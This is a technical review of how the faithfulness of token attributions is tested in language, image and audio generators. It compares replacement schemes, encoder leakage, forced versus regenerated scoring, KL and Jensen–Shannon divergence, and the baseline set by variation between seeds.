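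The choice of replacement also changed which attribution methods ranked highest. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh ranked six methods under each of the seven replacements and measured how well the rankings agreed. For the fine-tuned model, all seven gave similar rankings. For the instruction-tuned model, the three editors gave closely matching rankings, while the rankings from deletion, the two special tokens and zeroed attention correlated poorly. This is good evidence that the standard replacements are unreliable on off-the-shelf models, but weaker evidence that the editors' rankings are correct, because all three editors learned the same task in the same way and could share the same biases.

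With the Pythia-1.4B editor on SST-2, masking tokens chosen by gradient norm flipped the fine-tuned model's label in 67.5% of texts, compared with 22.5% for random tokens. For the instruction-tuned model, the figures were 34.5% and 21.0%. On AG-News, no method consistently beat random selection for the instruction-tuned model. The attributions may be worse for that model, or the editor may be worse at changing its answers, and the flip rate alone is not enough to distinguish these explanations.

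The biggest drawback of rewriting is that it adds content. If the label flips after "gorgeous" becomes "tedious", the cause could be the loss of "gorgeous" or the arrival of "tedious". The test therefore measures how much control the marked positions give over the answer, which is not quite the same as whether the original words were necessary. The editor is also given the target label, and Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh warn that it may exploit shortcuts in the model under test. The method needs a lot of compute on long texts, and they tested it only on classification. A generated story or sound clip has no runner-up label, so an evaluator would first have to decide what counts as a flip.

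### Results on newer models

These experiments are two years old and used a model with about two billion parameters. *ICE* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026) reports a broader comparison on seven language models with up to eight billion parameters, including versions of Llama 3, Qwen 2.5 and Mistral. These are still small by current standards, but most are newer than Gemma-2b.

One keep test retains the top 20% of tokens and either deletes the rest or replaces them with tokens from other texts in the dataset, after filtering out words that give away the label. Its score is a win rate, the percentage of random token sets of the same size that do worse than the kept tokens. A win rate of 50% is no better than chance.

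The worked example is the review "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie", which a model rates as positive with a probability of 0.78. With no review text, the probability is 0.50. Keeping only the marked words, "gorgeous seductive", gives 0.72, which preserves 0.22 of the 0.28 difference, or 79%. Filling the gaps with random tokens gives "gorgeous a seductive an" and lowers the probability to 0.61, which preserves only 39%. The win rate falls from 92% to 68%.

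The largest change was for Llama 3.2 on e-SNLI, a dataset in which the model decides whether one sentence follows from another:

| Model, dataset and attribution method | Win rate with deletion | Win rate with random tokens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.2, e-SNLI, attention | 86.4% | 42.6% |
| Llama 3.2, e-SNLI, gradient | 83.7% | 83.4% |
| Llama 3.2, IMDB, attention | 71.3% | 91.8% |
| Qwen 2.5, e-SNLI, attention | 77.3% | 77.5% |

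On e-SNLI, attention narrowly beats the gradient method for Llama 3.2 if the evaluator deletes tokens. If the evaluator fills the gaps instead, attention does worse than chance and the gradient method does much better than attention. On the long IMDB reviews, switching from deleting to filling has the opposite effect, probably because deleting 80% of a long review damages it more than replacing those words with others.

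Cases this extreme were uncommon. The choice between the two replacements changed whether attention met Basu and Chakraborty's threshold for positive evidence (a win rate of 55%) in only five of 28 combinations of model and dataset. On short texts, the median gap between the two replacements was 1.7 percentage points. An evaluator who uses only deletion will therefore usually reach the same verdict as with the other replacement, but can't tell from deletion alone whether a given case is an exception.

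Mask symbols did much worse than deletion. On SST-2 with GPT-2, attention had a win rate of 59.8% with deletion, 12.9% with the unknown token and 13.4% with the padding token. The test used 100 examples and an old model, but the result fits Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh's finding that special tokens produce the oddest inputs.

Random tokens also produce unnatural text, such as "gorgeous a seductive an". Basu and Chakraborty accept that every method of removal creates inputs unlike the training data, and that words from the same dataset may restore some of the information the test is meant to remove. They therefore recommend reporting results for at least two replacements and treating any gap between them as uncertainty about the result.

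Recent evaluations often still use only one type of replacement. In *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, the proposed method won all 40 comparisons on Llama 3 8B and Qwen 3 8B, but all of them used end-of-sequence tokens to replace parts of the prompt. The result would be more convincing if the method also won with deletion or random words.

### Retraining, and other replies to the objection

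If altered inputs are odd because they were absent from the model's training data, one remedy is to train on them. Hooker and colleagues (2019) proposed doing this with ROAR ("remove and retrain"). The evaluator removes the parts the attribution marks as important from both the training and test data, trains a new model on what is left, and measures how much accuracy falls. Because the new model was trained on inputs with gaps, their oddness can no longer explain a drop.

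However, ROAR tests a retrained model instead of the original. Suppose the original model classified "a cheerful, happy tune" using only the word "cheerful". A model retrained without "cheerful" can learn to use "happy", and its accuracy may not fall. "Cheerful" would look unimportant under ROAR, even though the original model relied on it. ROAR measures how much useful information the remaining words contain, which is only indirect evidence of how the original model used the removed ones.

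Retraining also takes a lot of compute, since comparing six attribution methods at five removal levels requires 30 training runs. That may be practical for a small classifier but rarely is for a large generator, and someone who can only send prompts to a commercial model can't retrain it at all.

F-Fidelity (Zheng et al., 2025) fine-tunes the model to adapt it to altered inputs. Basu and Chakraborty object that this measures how faithful an explanation would be if the model understood altered inputs, whereas an auditor needs to know how faithful it is to the model people are using. They also estimate that fine-tuning takes hours for each configuration, compared with minutes for their own method.

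A developer who is still building a model can include the alterations in its original training. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) makes this part of its definition of faithfulness. Under that definition, an attribution must predict the effects of specified alterations to within a set tolerance, and the model's training must have covered those alterations. A test that masks tokens is therefore valid only if the model was trained on masked inputs. This is a sensible standard for new models, but it doesn't help someone evaluating an existing one.

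Zaman and Belinkov avoid removing any of the input. They give a multilingual model the same sentence in two languages and check whether the attribution favours matching words in both. Both sentences are natural, so the out-of-distribution objection doesn't apply. When the attributions explained the model's top prediction, the average correlation between the two languages was 0.72 for one gradient-based method and 0.003 for another. However, the method measures consistency rather than faithfulness, because it doesn't test whether the output depended on the marked words. An attribution that always marked the nouns would score well whether or not the model relied on them.

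The objection matters less when the evaluator has a specific change in mind. A developer who plans to delete "without thunder" from a prompt should test exactly that deletion, because the model will receive the shortened prompt and the developer needs to know how it reacts, even if the prompt is odd. The objection is much stronger when the evaluator wants to infer what information the model used in the original prompt.

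### What a text encoder leaves behind

Masking inside a model can also fail in the opposite way, by leaving information about the removed word in the altered input. The vector that a text encoder produces for a token also depends on the surrounding words, so "bank" can get different vectors in "river bank" and "savings bank". Kang and colleagues apply their mask after the encoder has finished, when the vector for "barks" may already carry some information about "dog". Masking "dog" would not remove that information.

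Such a leak would make the remove test understate the importance of the marked words, since part of their influence would survive their removal. It would also make the keep test overstate how much of the output the marked words can account for, because the kept vectors would still carry traces of the removed words. For AudioGen, this is inferred from the model's design rather than measured. The available measurements come from image generators.

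Li, van de Weijer and colleagues (2024), in *Get What You Want, Not What You Don't*, gave the image generator Stable Diffusion the prompt "a man without glasses", and it drew a man with glasses. They set the vector for "glasses" to zero, but the glasses remained. Stable Diffusion pads every prompt to 77 positions, mostly with end-of-text symbols, and zeroing only the padding vectors didn't remove the glasses either. The glasses disappeared only when they zeroed both, which often changed the image in other unexpected ways.

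This suggests that the end-of-text vectors also contained information about "glasses", but the evidence consists of example images. Stable Diffusion often adds glasses when the prompt is just "a man", so some of the remaining glasses could come from that tendency instead of the end-of-text vectors.

In *Follow the Flow*, Kaplan, Toker and colleagues (2025) measured leakage more systematically, mainly in FLUX-schnell, whose main text encoder, like AudioGen's, belongs to the T5 family. They encoded the whole prompt, kept the vectors for one item (a word or phrase for a single concept) and replaced all the others with padding vectors. If the vectors kept for "reflection" in "tree reflection in the lake" produced an image with a lake, and the prompt "reflection" alone did not, information had flowed from "lake" to "reflection".

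A flow appeared in 1,699 of 15,950 pairs of items, or about 11%. The true figure could be rather different, because a vision-language model judged the images and matched human judgements in only 81% of a small sample of such cases. Still, most items seem to stay separate in this encoder.

The leaks that do occur can greatly affect the image. Kaplan and colleagues collected 110 prompts that FLUX tended to misread, such as "bats fly around a baseball stadium", which produced images of baseball bats. Replacing the misread item's vectors with vectors encoded without the misleading context cut the misreadings in FLUX-schnell from 94% of prompts to 14%. This shows that the image generator was using the leaked information.

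The direction of the leak depends on the encoder. In T5 encoders, each token's vector can include information from any other token in the prompt. In CLIP, another common encoder, each vector includes information only from its own token and earlier ones. *A Cat Is A Cat (Not A Dog!)* (2024) gives the example "a cat and a dog", where the vector for "dog" includes information about "cat" but not the reverse. With such an encoder, masking an early word is less effective than masking a late one, because the vectors after it still include information about it.

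Words made of several tokens cause a similar problem. In Kaplan and colleagues' example, the encoder splits "pelican" into "pe", "lic" and "an", and only the vector for "lic" produces a pelican. An evaluator who masks "pe" and "an" will see no change, so masking all the tokens of a word together is safer.

Spingarn, Cohen and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence in *Text-to-Image Models Need Less from Text Encoders Than You Think* that leakage may often be harmless. They replaced each word's vector with its average over unrelated sentences where the word appears in the same position, which removes information about the rest of the prompt. Three recent image generators, including FLUX.2, produced images about as good as those from the full vectors, so they evidently don't need that information in most cases.

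This result doesn't show whether a generator would use such traces in a remove test. Spingarn and colleagues kept a vector for every word, so their generator never had to rely on traces. A generator might ignore the trace of "dog" in a neighbouring vector while the vector for "dog" is available, but use the trace once that vector is removed.

The simplest way to keep a removed word's information out of the other vectors is to delete the word before the encoder runs, although this brings back the out-of-distribution objection. For masking at the encoder's output, *Padding Tone* (2025) replaces unwanted vectors with "clean" ones, produced by running the encoder on a sequence made only of padding. These contain nothing from the prompt and are normal inputs for the image generator. If the evaluator replaces the padding vectors too, this removes leftover information from the padding, but traces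 of the word remain in the vectors for the other words. In a language model without a separate encoder, blocking attention to a token at every layer should prevent the leak, since no other position can then receive information from it.

An evaluator can also test for the leak directly. "A dog and a bell" is a better prompt for this than "A dog barks while rain falls", because "barks" implies a dog even without any leakage. The evaluator masks "dog" after the encoder, generates many clips, and compares them with clips generated from "a bell", encoded separately. If barking is clearly more common in the masked clips, the other vectors probably still carry information about the dog.

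## Turning the change in output into a score

After the model responds to the altered prompt, the evaluator has to express the change in output as a number. Different questions need different measurements. Asking why one clip contains barking concerns a single output, whereas asking what "dog" contributes to the prompt "a dog barks while rain falls" concerns the whole range of clips that the prompt can produce.

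### One output or a range of outputs

Forced scoring keeps the original output fixed and computes the probability the model assigns to it under the altered prompt, so it suits questions about one output. When the question is about the range of outputs the model could produce, the evaluator can use regeneration, which means sampling new outputs from the altered prompt and comparing them with the originals.

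Forced scoring has no sampling noise because the model generates nothing new. Repeating it gives the same score, and an unaltered prompt gives a change of exactly zero. However, it does not show what the model would produce instead. If removing "dog barks" makes the barking clip a thousand times less probable, the new clips might contain a cat, only rain, or a slightly different dog. Forced scoring also requires the model's probabilities, and many commercial models return only text. In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic, so they designed their method to need only sampled answers.

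Regeneration shows what a user would get, but an unaltered prompt usually scores above zero because of the seed floor.

### Scores that hold the output fixed

The simplest forced score is the drop in the probability of the original output, which Chang and colleagues maximise in their search. For a long output, this score barely distinguishes small effects from large ones. The probability of a text is the product of its token probabilities, so a 100-token text whose tokens each have a probability of 0.8 has a total probability of about 2 × 10<sup>−10</sup>. If the altered prompt lowers each token's probability to 0.7, the total drops by about 2 × 10<sup>−10</sup>. Lowering each to 0.1 gives almost the same drop, because both changes remove nearly all of the original probability.

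Taking logarithms solves this. Call the original prompt x, the altered prompt x′ and the original output y, with tokens y<sub>1</sub>, y<sub>2</sub> and so on:

log-probability drop = ln p(y | x) − ln p(y | x′)

The drop in the output's log probability equals the sum of the drops at each token. In the example, the total drop is 13.4 nats if each token's probability falls to 0.7 and 207.9 nats if it falls to 0.1. A nat is the unit for natural logarithms, and a drop of one nat means the output became about 2.7 times less probable. Dividing by the length gives 0.13 and 2.08 nats per token, which makes outputs of different lengths easier to compare.

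A per-token average can still understate the effect of a deletion, because the model also reads the earlier tokens of the original output. Suppose the evaluator deletes "doctor" and "patient" from a prompt for a story. The first "doctor" in the story becomes much less probable, but the probability of the second hardly changes, since the model has just read the first. Over a long story the average drop may be small, even though the deleted words determined the subject. Reporting the total drop as well, or the drop at each token, shows the effect that the average hides.

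Amara, Sevastjanova and El-Assady (2024), in *SYNTAXSHAP*, avoid the length problem by scoring only the next token. Their fidelity is a keep test:

Fid(t) = average of [p(ŷ | x) − p(ŷ | x<sub>t</sub>)]

Here ŷ is the most probable next token given the full sentence, x<sub>t</sub> is the sentence with only its top-scoring t% of words, and the average is over all test sentences. This is ERASER's sufficiency, computed for a token instead of a label.

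Many sentences have several good continuations, though. GPT-2 continued "Studio executive is an employee of a film" with "studio", but "company" or "firm" would also fit. If the probability moves from "studio" to "company", fidelity registers a large change although the meaning is nearly the same. Amara and colleagues therefore added two scores that use the K most probable tokens under the full sentence, with K set to 10:

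div@K = average of the sum, over those K tokens, of [p(token | x) − p(token | x<sub>t</sub>)]

acc@K = average share of those K tokens that are still among the K most probable after the change

The first of these formulas, div@K, measures how much probability has left the original top ten. Moving probability between two words in the top ten doesn't change the score. This is intended for a shift from "studio" to "company", but it also applies to a shift from "good" to "bad" after "The film was". If K covered the whole vocabulary, div@K would always be zero, because the probabilities before and after the change each add up to 1.

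The experiment used single sentences of 5 to 15 tokens with the last token removed, and kept half of the words. These are the div@10 scores, where lower is better:

| Method | Mistral 7B, Negation | Mistral 7B, Generics | GPT-2, Negation | GPT-2, Generics |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random words | 0.574 | 0.711 | 0.501 | 0.572 |
| Deleting one word at a time | 0.594 | 0.760 | 0.239 | 0.257 |
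| SyntaxShap | 0.499 | 0.638 | 0.273 | 0.350 |

Deleting one word at a time gave the best explanations for GPT-2 but worse-than-random ones for Mistral 7B, so a method's good score on one model is weak evidence that it will work on another. SyntaxShap did better than random words on both models, but on Mistral 7B the probabilities of the top ten tokens still fell by a total of at least 0.499.

Amara and colleagues propose div@K and acc@K to account for the randomness of language models. These metrics use more of the model's probabilities than fidelity does, but they never sample an output, so they amount to forced scoring of ten candidates instead of one. Amara and colleagues themselves call for further methods that address randomness.

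KL divergence goes further and uses the whole vocabulary. PyTorch's *kl divergence* documentation gives the standard formula for two distributions P and Q:

KL(P ‖ Q) = sum over all options i of P<sub>i</sub> × ln(P<sub>i</sub> / Q<sub>i</sub>)

In next-token KL, P contains the probabilities of every possible next token under the original prompt, and Q contains those under the altered prompt. The evaluator can compute the KL at each position of the fixed output and average the results. Unlike div@K, next-token KL is sensitive to any movement of probability between tokens, but it does not separate replacing a word with a synonym from replacing it with its opposite.

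Forced scoring can also estimate how much altering the prompt changes the distribution of outputs, if the evaluator scores many outputs sampled from the original prompt. The average drop in their log-probability approximates the KL divergence between the model's output distributions under the original and altered prompts. A single output can have a negative drop, but the true average cannot be negative. This method still gives no example of what the altered prompt would produce.

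### Scores that compare regenerated outputs

With regeneration, the evaluator has to decide what makes two outputs similar. For text, one can compare words. BLEU measures how many short word sequences in the new text also appear in the original, with a penalty if the new text is shorter than the original. ROUGE-L is based on the longest sequence of words that the texts share in the same order. Both treat a good paraphrase as a large change.

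The other common option is to compare meaning. An embedding model turns each text into a vector, and the score is the cosine similarity of the two vectors, which is 1 if they point in the same direction. Amara, Sevastjanova and El-Assady (2025), in *Concept-Level Explainability for Auditing & Steering LLM Responses*, use this both to produce attributions, with a method called ConceptX, and to test them:

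SimFid(τ) = average of cos(E(response to the top τ% of words), E(target))

E is the embedding model, and the test's target is the generative model's original response. The researchers replaced the removed words with ellipses and varied τ from 0% to 100% in steps of ten percentage points. They sampled 1,000 prompts from Alpaca, a set of general instructions, and ran the models with greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token.

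Greedy decoding involves no random sampling, so the test is repeatable. But it limits the result to one output, which a user of a sampling system may never see. It also makes the text respond unevenly to changes in token probabilities. If the top two tokens at some step have probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49, a tiny change can swap them and alter the rest of the response. If the top token has a probability of 0.95, even a large drop may leave the text identical.

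Cosine similarity has no natural scale either. Two responses that give opposite advice on the same topic can have similar vectors, so a similarity of 0.8 may or may not reflect a serious change. Comparing it with the similarity after removing random words from the input gives some idea of whether it does.

Amara and colleagues also argue that earlier methods based on log-probabilities suit only single-token tasks. That seems too strong, since Chang and colleagues use forced scoring on whole responses. The better objection is that forced scoring measures how much the probability of one exact wording changes, and users often don't care about the wording.

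Embeddings allow a choice of target, which forced scoring does not. ConceptX can value each word by how far it moves the response towards a chosen idea, such as "woman", instead of towards the original response. The researchers tested this on 240 neutral instructions followed by "You are a woman." or "You are a man." The method ranked the gender word first nearly twice as often when the target was the gender as when it was the original response. Choosing the target this way is useful to an auditor who already suspects gender bias.

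The advantage did not carry over to harmful responses. When Amara and colleagues deleted the top word from prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, attacks succeeded 31.5% of the time when the attribution target was "harmful" and 28.1% when it was the original response. Deleting a random word gave 38.3%, and leaving the prompts alone gave 46.3%. A separate model judged the new responses in this test, so the score did not depend on the embeddings that produced the attributions.

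### Running a classifier on the new output

Sound has no words to compare, so Kang and colleagues used PaSST, a classifier that assigns sound labels to clips. Call the original clip Z, the keep-test clip Z<sub>F</sub> and the remove-test clip Z<sub>CF</sub>. Let q be PaSST's label probabilities for a clip and y the top label for the original clip. The four scores, each averaged over all prompts, are:

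- Fid<sub>F</sub> = q(Z)<sub>y</sub> − q(Z<sub>F</sub>)<sub>y</sub>
- Fid<sub>CF</sub> = q(Z)<sub>y</sub> − q(Z<sub>CF</sub>)<sub>y</sub>
- KL<sub>F</sub> = KL(q(Z) ‖ q(Z<sub>F</sub>))
- KL<sub>CF</sub> = KL(q(Z) ‖ q(Z<sub>CF</sub>))

Low keep-test scores and high remove-test scores are again good. The researchers compared AudioGenX with a mask of random values between 0 and 1:

| Method | Fid<sub>F</sub> | Fid<sub>CF</sub> | KL<sub>F</sub> | KL<sub>CF</sub> |
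| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random mask | 0.196 | 0.195 | 1.884 | 1.932 |
| AudioGenX | 0.132 | 0.405 | 1.416 | 4.259 |

The random mask scores about the same on both tests, as expected, since 1 minus a random value is also a random value. AudioGenX does much better than the random mask on the remove test and somewhat better on the keep test. Its KL<sub>CF</sub> of 4.259 means that the labels PaSST gave to the original clip typically became about 70 times less probable (e<sup>4.259</sup>).

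AudioGenX explains one clip, but the test generates new ones with different seeds. In the prompt about water and birds, "birds" may have produced the birdsong in the first clip, yet a new clip can lack birdsong simply because of the new draw. Forced scoring of the original audio tokens would fit the claim better. But AudioGenX already does something close to this when it builds an attribution. It takes the original clip's tokens as given and compares the decoder's internal vectors with and without the mask. Regenerating the clips is therefore a more independent check than repeating that calculation.

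### Comparing distributions of answers

If the output is a choice from a short list, the evaluator doesn't need a classifier. Matton and colleagues studied multiple-choice questions and asked whether models' written explanations mention the parts of a question that really affected their answers. To measure the real effect, they had GPT-4o identify the concepts in each question, such as the ages of two job candidates, and rewrite the question with one concept changed or removed. The effect of a concept is then:

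effect = average over its alternative values of KL(answers to the altered question ‖ answers to the original question)

In one example, GPT-3.5 chose between a man (candidate A) and a woman (candidate B) for a nursing job. Over 100 trials, it chose B 74% of the time. After the researchers swapped the genders and changed nothing else, it chose B only 30% of the time. These percentages give a KL divergence of 0.42 nats. An evaluator who sampled only one answer to each version would see no effect about 40% of the time, because the two answers would match.

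For their main experiments, Matton and colleagues collected 50 answers to each version of a question. They avoided computing KL directly from the observed percentages, which they note gives high-variance estimates when samples are small. An answer with a true probability of 2% has a 36% chance of never appearing in 50 samples. If it is missing for the original question but appears once for the altered one, the formula divides by zero and the KL is infinite.

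They instead fitted one statistical model to the whole dataset. It assumes that related concepts, such as race and gender, have effects of similar size, although the direction can vary between questions. This gives more stable estimates from the same number of answers, but it also pulls the estimated effect for an unusual question towards the estimates for the others.

One question described a rich man and a low-income man helping with a bake sale and asked who was "generally incompetent". The effect of the men's wealth was 0.64 for GPT-4o, 0.28 for GPT-3.5 and 0.03 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. GPT-4o almost always answered "undetermined" to the original question, and its explanations never mentioned wealth. When the men's wealth was removed from the question, it often chose the man who was asking for help.

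Matton and colleagues define faithfulness as the correlation between each concept's effect and how often the explanations mention it. For Claude on this question, faithfulness was 0.45, with a 90% interval from −0.18 to 1.00. All three concepts had an effect of 0.03, so the correlation depends on differences too small to show at two decimal places. Because a correlation does not reflect the size of the effects, it is safer to look at the effects first.

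### Five scores on the same alterations

Chang and colleagues used forced scoring and regeneration in the same experiment, so the two can be compared. They ran Llama 2 7B-Chat and Vicuna 7B on about 110 prompts from each of three datasets: Alpaca, technology news and questions about mental health. They removed three tokens from each prompt and computed five scores. BLEU, ROUGE-L and embedding similarity compare the new response with the original. The probability ratio divides the probability of the original response under the altered prompt by its probability under the full prompt. The fifth score is a KL divergence, with the distribution under the altered prompt as the first argument.

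For Llama 2 on the mental-health questions, the results were:

| Method | BLEU | ROUGE-L (F1) | Embedding similarity | Probability ratio | KL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random tokens | 0.723 | 0.615 | 0.787 | 0.958 | 0.023 |
| Captum (one token at a time) | 0.640 | 0.494 | 0.663 | 0.760 | 0.189 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.646 | 0.498 | 0.687 | 0.836 | 0.117 |
| XPrompt | 0.575 | 0.403 | 0.602 | 0.710 | 0.238 |

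Lower is better for every score except KL. XPrompt did best on all five scores for both models on all three datasets, but some of its leads were tiny. For Vicuna on these questions, its embedding similarity was 0.620 against 0.627 for Captum, on 100 prompts.

In the first row, the ratio of 0.958 shows that removing random tokens barely changes the probability of the original response. Chang and colleagues take it as evidence that the output barely changes, but the regenerated responses had a ROUGE-L of only 0.615, so a user would have read a noticeably different text. Both results can be true because the model assigns about the same probability to many different pieces of advice. A small change to the input, or sampling again, can therefore produce a different one while the original remains almost as probable as before.

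XPrompt's lead was also larger on the scores closest to the quantity it optimises. Measured against random removal for Llama 2 on the news prompts, XPrompt lowered the probability ratio 2.7 times as much as integrated gradients, the second-best method, but lowered the embedding similarity only 1.4 times as much. The regenerated text is therefore better evidence than the probability ratio that XPrompt found important words.

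The forced scores are hard to interpret. In the published formula, the ratio compares the probabilities of whole responses. Yet in a separate test of the search, the average log-probability of the original response fell from −42.4 after one iteration to −69.4 after fifty, which corresponds to a fall in probability by a factor of more than 500 billion. Average ratios between 0.3 and 1 are hard to reconcile with changes of that size, so the ratios may be averaged over tokens. The KL is also unclear, because its formula uses the probability of one response and doesn't specify the alternatives over which the KL sums.

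### A worked example

Suppose a classifier has three labels and gives the original clip the probabilities dog 0.7, rain 0.2 and speech 0.1. The altered clip might get any of the distributions below. Fidelity is 0.7 minus the altered clip's probability of "dog".

| New clip (dog, rain, speech) | Fidelity | KL, original first | KL, altered first | Jensen–Shannon |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A: 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.027 | 0.029 | 0.007 |
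| B: 0.1, 0.6, 0.3 | 0.6 | 1.033 | 0.794 | 0.205 |
| C: 0.7, 0.05, 0.25 | 0 | 0.186 | 0.160 | 0.041 |
| D: 0.7, 0.299999, 0.000001 | 0 | 1.070 | 0.122 | 0.040 |

For clip A, the KL with the original first is:

0.7 × ln(0.7/0.6) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.3) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.1) = 0.108 − 0.081 + 0 = 0.027

For clip B, KL is 1.362 − 0.220 − 0.110 = 1.033 (the terms are rounded). Both fidelity and KL show a small change for A and a large one for B, but they differ for clip C, where the dog is as prominent as before but most of the rain has gone and speech has appeared. Fidelity is 0 because it depends only on the top label, while KL is 0 + 0.277 − 0.092 = 0.186. An attribution that omitted "rain" could therefore pass a keep test scored by fidelity alone.

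Averaging signed differences can cancel out opposite changes. If an alteration lowers the top label's probability by 0.4 for half of the prompts and raises it by 0.4 for the other half, the average fidelity is 0. Amara and colleagues' formula for SyntaxShap and Kang and colleagues' formula for audio both average signed differences. Taking absolute values prevents the cancellation, but then random variation between prompts or clips adds to the score. Showing the spread of individual scores next to the average avoids having to choose between signed and absolute differences.

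### The direction of KL and the weight of small probabilities

KL is asymmetric, so its value depends on which distribution comes first. With the original first, it is high when something in the original has almost disappeared; with the altered output first, it is high when something almost absent from the original has appeared. Kang et al. put the original first, while Chang et al. and Matton et al. put the altered output first. A PaSST-based KL implementation on Hugging Face computes both directions and their sum but reports one direction by default.

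Clip D shows how much the order of the clips in the KL can matter. It differs from the original only in that a faint trace of speech has vanished and the rain is slightly more prominent. With the original first, D has a KL of 1.070, higher than the 1.033 for clip B, in which the dog has mostly disappeared. With the altered clip first, D has a KL of only 0.122, while B has 0.794.

The cause is the near-zero probability for speech. KL has no upper limit, and the term for speech, 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.000001), contributes 1.151 by itself. If the classifier had returned exactly zero, the KL would be infinite. Software usually avoids this by adding a small constant. The KL function in Facebook Research's *Module audiocraft.metrics.kld* adds one in a million by default. The size of the constant affects the result. A label that falls from 0.2 to zero contributes about 2.4 nats with a constant of one in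 a million and about 4.3 nats with one in ten billion.

An average KL can therefore depend mostly on a few clips, or on a few labels within each clip. Part of AudioGenX's 4.259 may come from such labels, but the published average does not show how much. Its fidelity of 0.405 is less affected, because a drop in one probability cannot exceed 1.

### What the classifier leaves out

Fidelity and KL can only detect changes in the classifier's labels. PaSST learned its labels from AudioSet, a large collection of tagged sound clips. The model card for another classifier fine-tuned on AudioSet, Hugging Face's *AST audio event classification*, gives 527 labels, including speech, music, dog and door. These are enough to detect that a dog's bark is missing, but a clip with barking followed by rain could get nearly the same label probabilities as one with rain followed by barking.

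A score based on labels is a weak test of attributions to words about order. Kang and colleagues found low average values for "followed" (0.185), "then" (0.116) and "before" (0.107). AudioGen may well ignore these words. But if it did use them to order the sounds, the score would hardly penalise an attribution that missed their effect. Words about distance or the number of sounds raise the same difficulty. To check order, an evaluator can run the classifier on short segments of each clip.

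A classifier trained on one kind of material may react to qualities that listeners ignore, so it is worth listening to the generated clips to check its scores.

### Normalising the labels before taking KL

Most sound clips contain several sounds at once, so audio taggers are usually multi-label, meaning each label gets its own probability and the probabilities don't have to add up to 1. KL divergence compares distributions that do add up to 1, so the evaluator has to check how the software converts the classifier's raw scores, called logits, into probabilities.

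The two standard ways to convert label scores into probabilities are softmax and sigmoid. Softmax makes the probabilities add up to 1, so raising one label's probability lowers the total for the others, while sigmoid computes each label's probability independently. The AST model card specifies sigmoid rather than softmax. The *audioldm eval* toolkit on GitHub reports a KL for each conversion.

Suppose a clip has logits of 3 for dog, 3 for rain and −3 for speech, and altering it lowers the dog logit to −3 and leaves the others unchanged. Under sigmoid, dog's probability falls from 0.95 to 0.05 and rain's stays at 0.95. Under softmax, dog's falls from 0.50 to nearly 0 and rain's rises from 0.50 to nearly 1, even though rain's logit hasn't changed. If rain had been slightly ahead as the top label, fidelity would be about −0.5 under softmax and 0 under sigmoid.

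The KL under softmax is 2.31 nats. Sigmoid probabilities don't fit the formula directly, and using them anyway can give a negative number, although a true KL is never negative. For example, if dog goes from 0.9 to 0.95 and rain from 0.8 to 0.9, the formula gives −0.143. A valid alternative is to compute a KL for each yes-or-no question, including the probability of "no", and add them up. In the example with the dog removed, this gives 2.72 nats.

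Kang and colleagues don't specify which conversion they used, so it isn't safe to compare their KL values with those from another toolkit. The comparison between AudioGenX and the other methods is still fair, because they all went through the same pipeline.

A related mistake is to pass probabilities to a function that expects unnormalised logits, as PyTorch's does. Applying softmax to the probabilities for the original clip and clip B would flatten both distributions and reduce the KL from 1.033 to about 0.10.

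### Jensen–Shannon divergence as a substitute

Jensen–Shannon divergence removes the asymmetry and the infinite values. It compares each distribution with M, the average of the two:

JS(P, Q) = ½ × KL(P ‖ M) + ½ × KL(Q ‖ M)

M is above zero wherever P or Q is, so the formula never divides a nonzero probability by zero. Swapping P and Q doesn't change the result, which ranges from 0 for identical distributions to ln 2 (about 0.693) for distributions that don't overlap.

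In the worked example, the Jensen–Shannon divergence is 0.205 for clip B, which lost the dog, and 0.040 for clip D, which lost a trace of speech, so losing the speech no longer counts for more than losing the dog. The divergence for clip C is 0.041, so unlike fidelity, it reflects the loss of rain.

Because Jensen–Shannon divergence has an upper limit, it flattens out near that limit. If a classifier assigns the original clip entirely to "dog", a new clip assigned entirely to "rain" scores 0.693, and so does one assigned entirely to "speech". KL can separate a label that has become a hundred times less probable from one that has become a million times less probable, while Jensen–Shannon treats them as nearly the same. This insensitivity to small probabilities is usually an advantage for a classifier's output, because its smallest probabilities are rarely reliable. It may not be an advantage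 for next-token probabilities, since a language model computes these directly and long texts depend on many small ones.

Switching to Jensen–Shannon doesn't fix the problems with the labels and their normalisation, or make a noisy comparison less noisy. Readers also can't convert a published average KL into a Jensen–Shannon score, because that requires the label probabilities for each clip. If evaluators publish those probabilities with their results, others can compute whichever score they trust.

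## Measuring the floor set by seed-to-seed variation

Kang and colleagues measured the seed floor for AudioGen by rerunning unaltered prompts with new seeds. The reruns had an average fidelity of 0.128 and KL of 1.318. On the keep test, AudioGenX's explanations had a fidelity of 0.132 and a KL of 1.416. Because this KL is only slightly above that of the reruns, it is little evidence that the explanations lose much of the original clip.

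### Why an unaltered prompt scores above zero

Suppose the prompt "a dog barks while rain falls" produces two kinds of clip equally often, one in which the dog drowns out the rain and one in which the rain drowns out the dog. A classifier with only two labels, dog and rain, gives the first kind the probabilities (0.9, 0.1) and the second (0.1, 0.9). Suppose also that an explanation is perfect, in the sense that the altered prompt in the keep test still produces both kinds of clip equally often.

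The evaluator generates one clip from the full prompt and another, with a new seed, from the altered prompt. Half the time the two clips are of the same kind, and fidelity and KL are both 0. The other half of the time they are of different kinds. The original top label then falls from 0.9 to 0.1, so fidelity is 0.8, and KL is:

0.9 × ln(0.9/0.1) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.9) = 1.758

On average, the perfect explanation has a fidelity of 0.4 and a KL of 0.879. Rerunning the unaltered prompt gives the same averages because it produces the same mix of clips.

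KL can't be negative, so nothing offsets the pairs that differ. Fidelity can be negative for a single pair of clips, but the rises and falls don't cancel out because the label is the evaluator's top-scoring sound in the original clip. That sound scores 0.9 in the original clip but averages only 0.5 in new clips.

The same argument works for any number of labels. In a new clip, the original's top label can't be more probable than the new clip's own top label, and the top labels of new clips are on average as probable as those of original clips. The average rerun fidelity therefore can't be below zero, and it is zero only if the original's top label is always the top label in the reruns.

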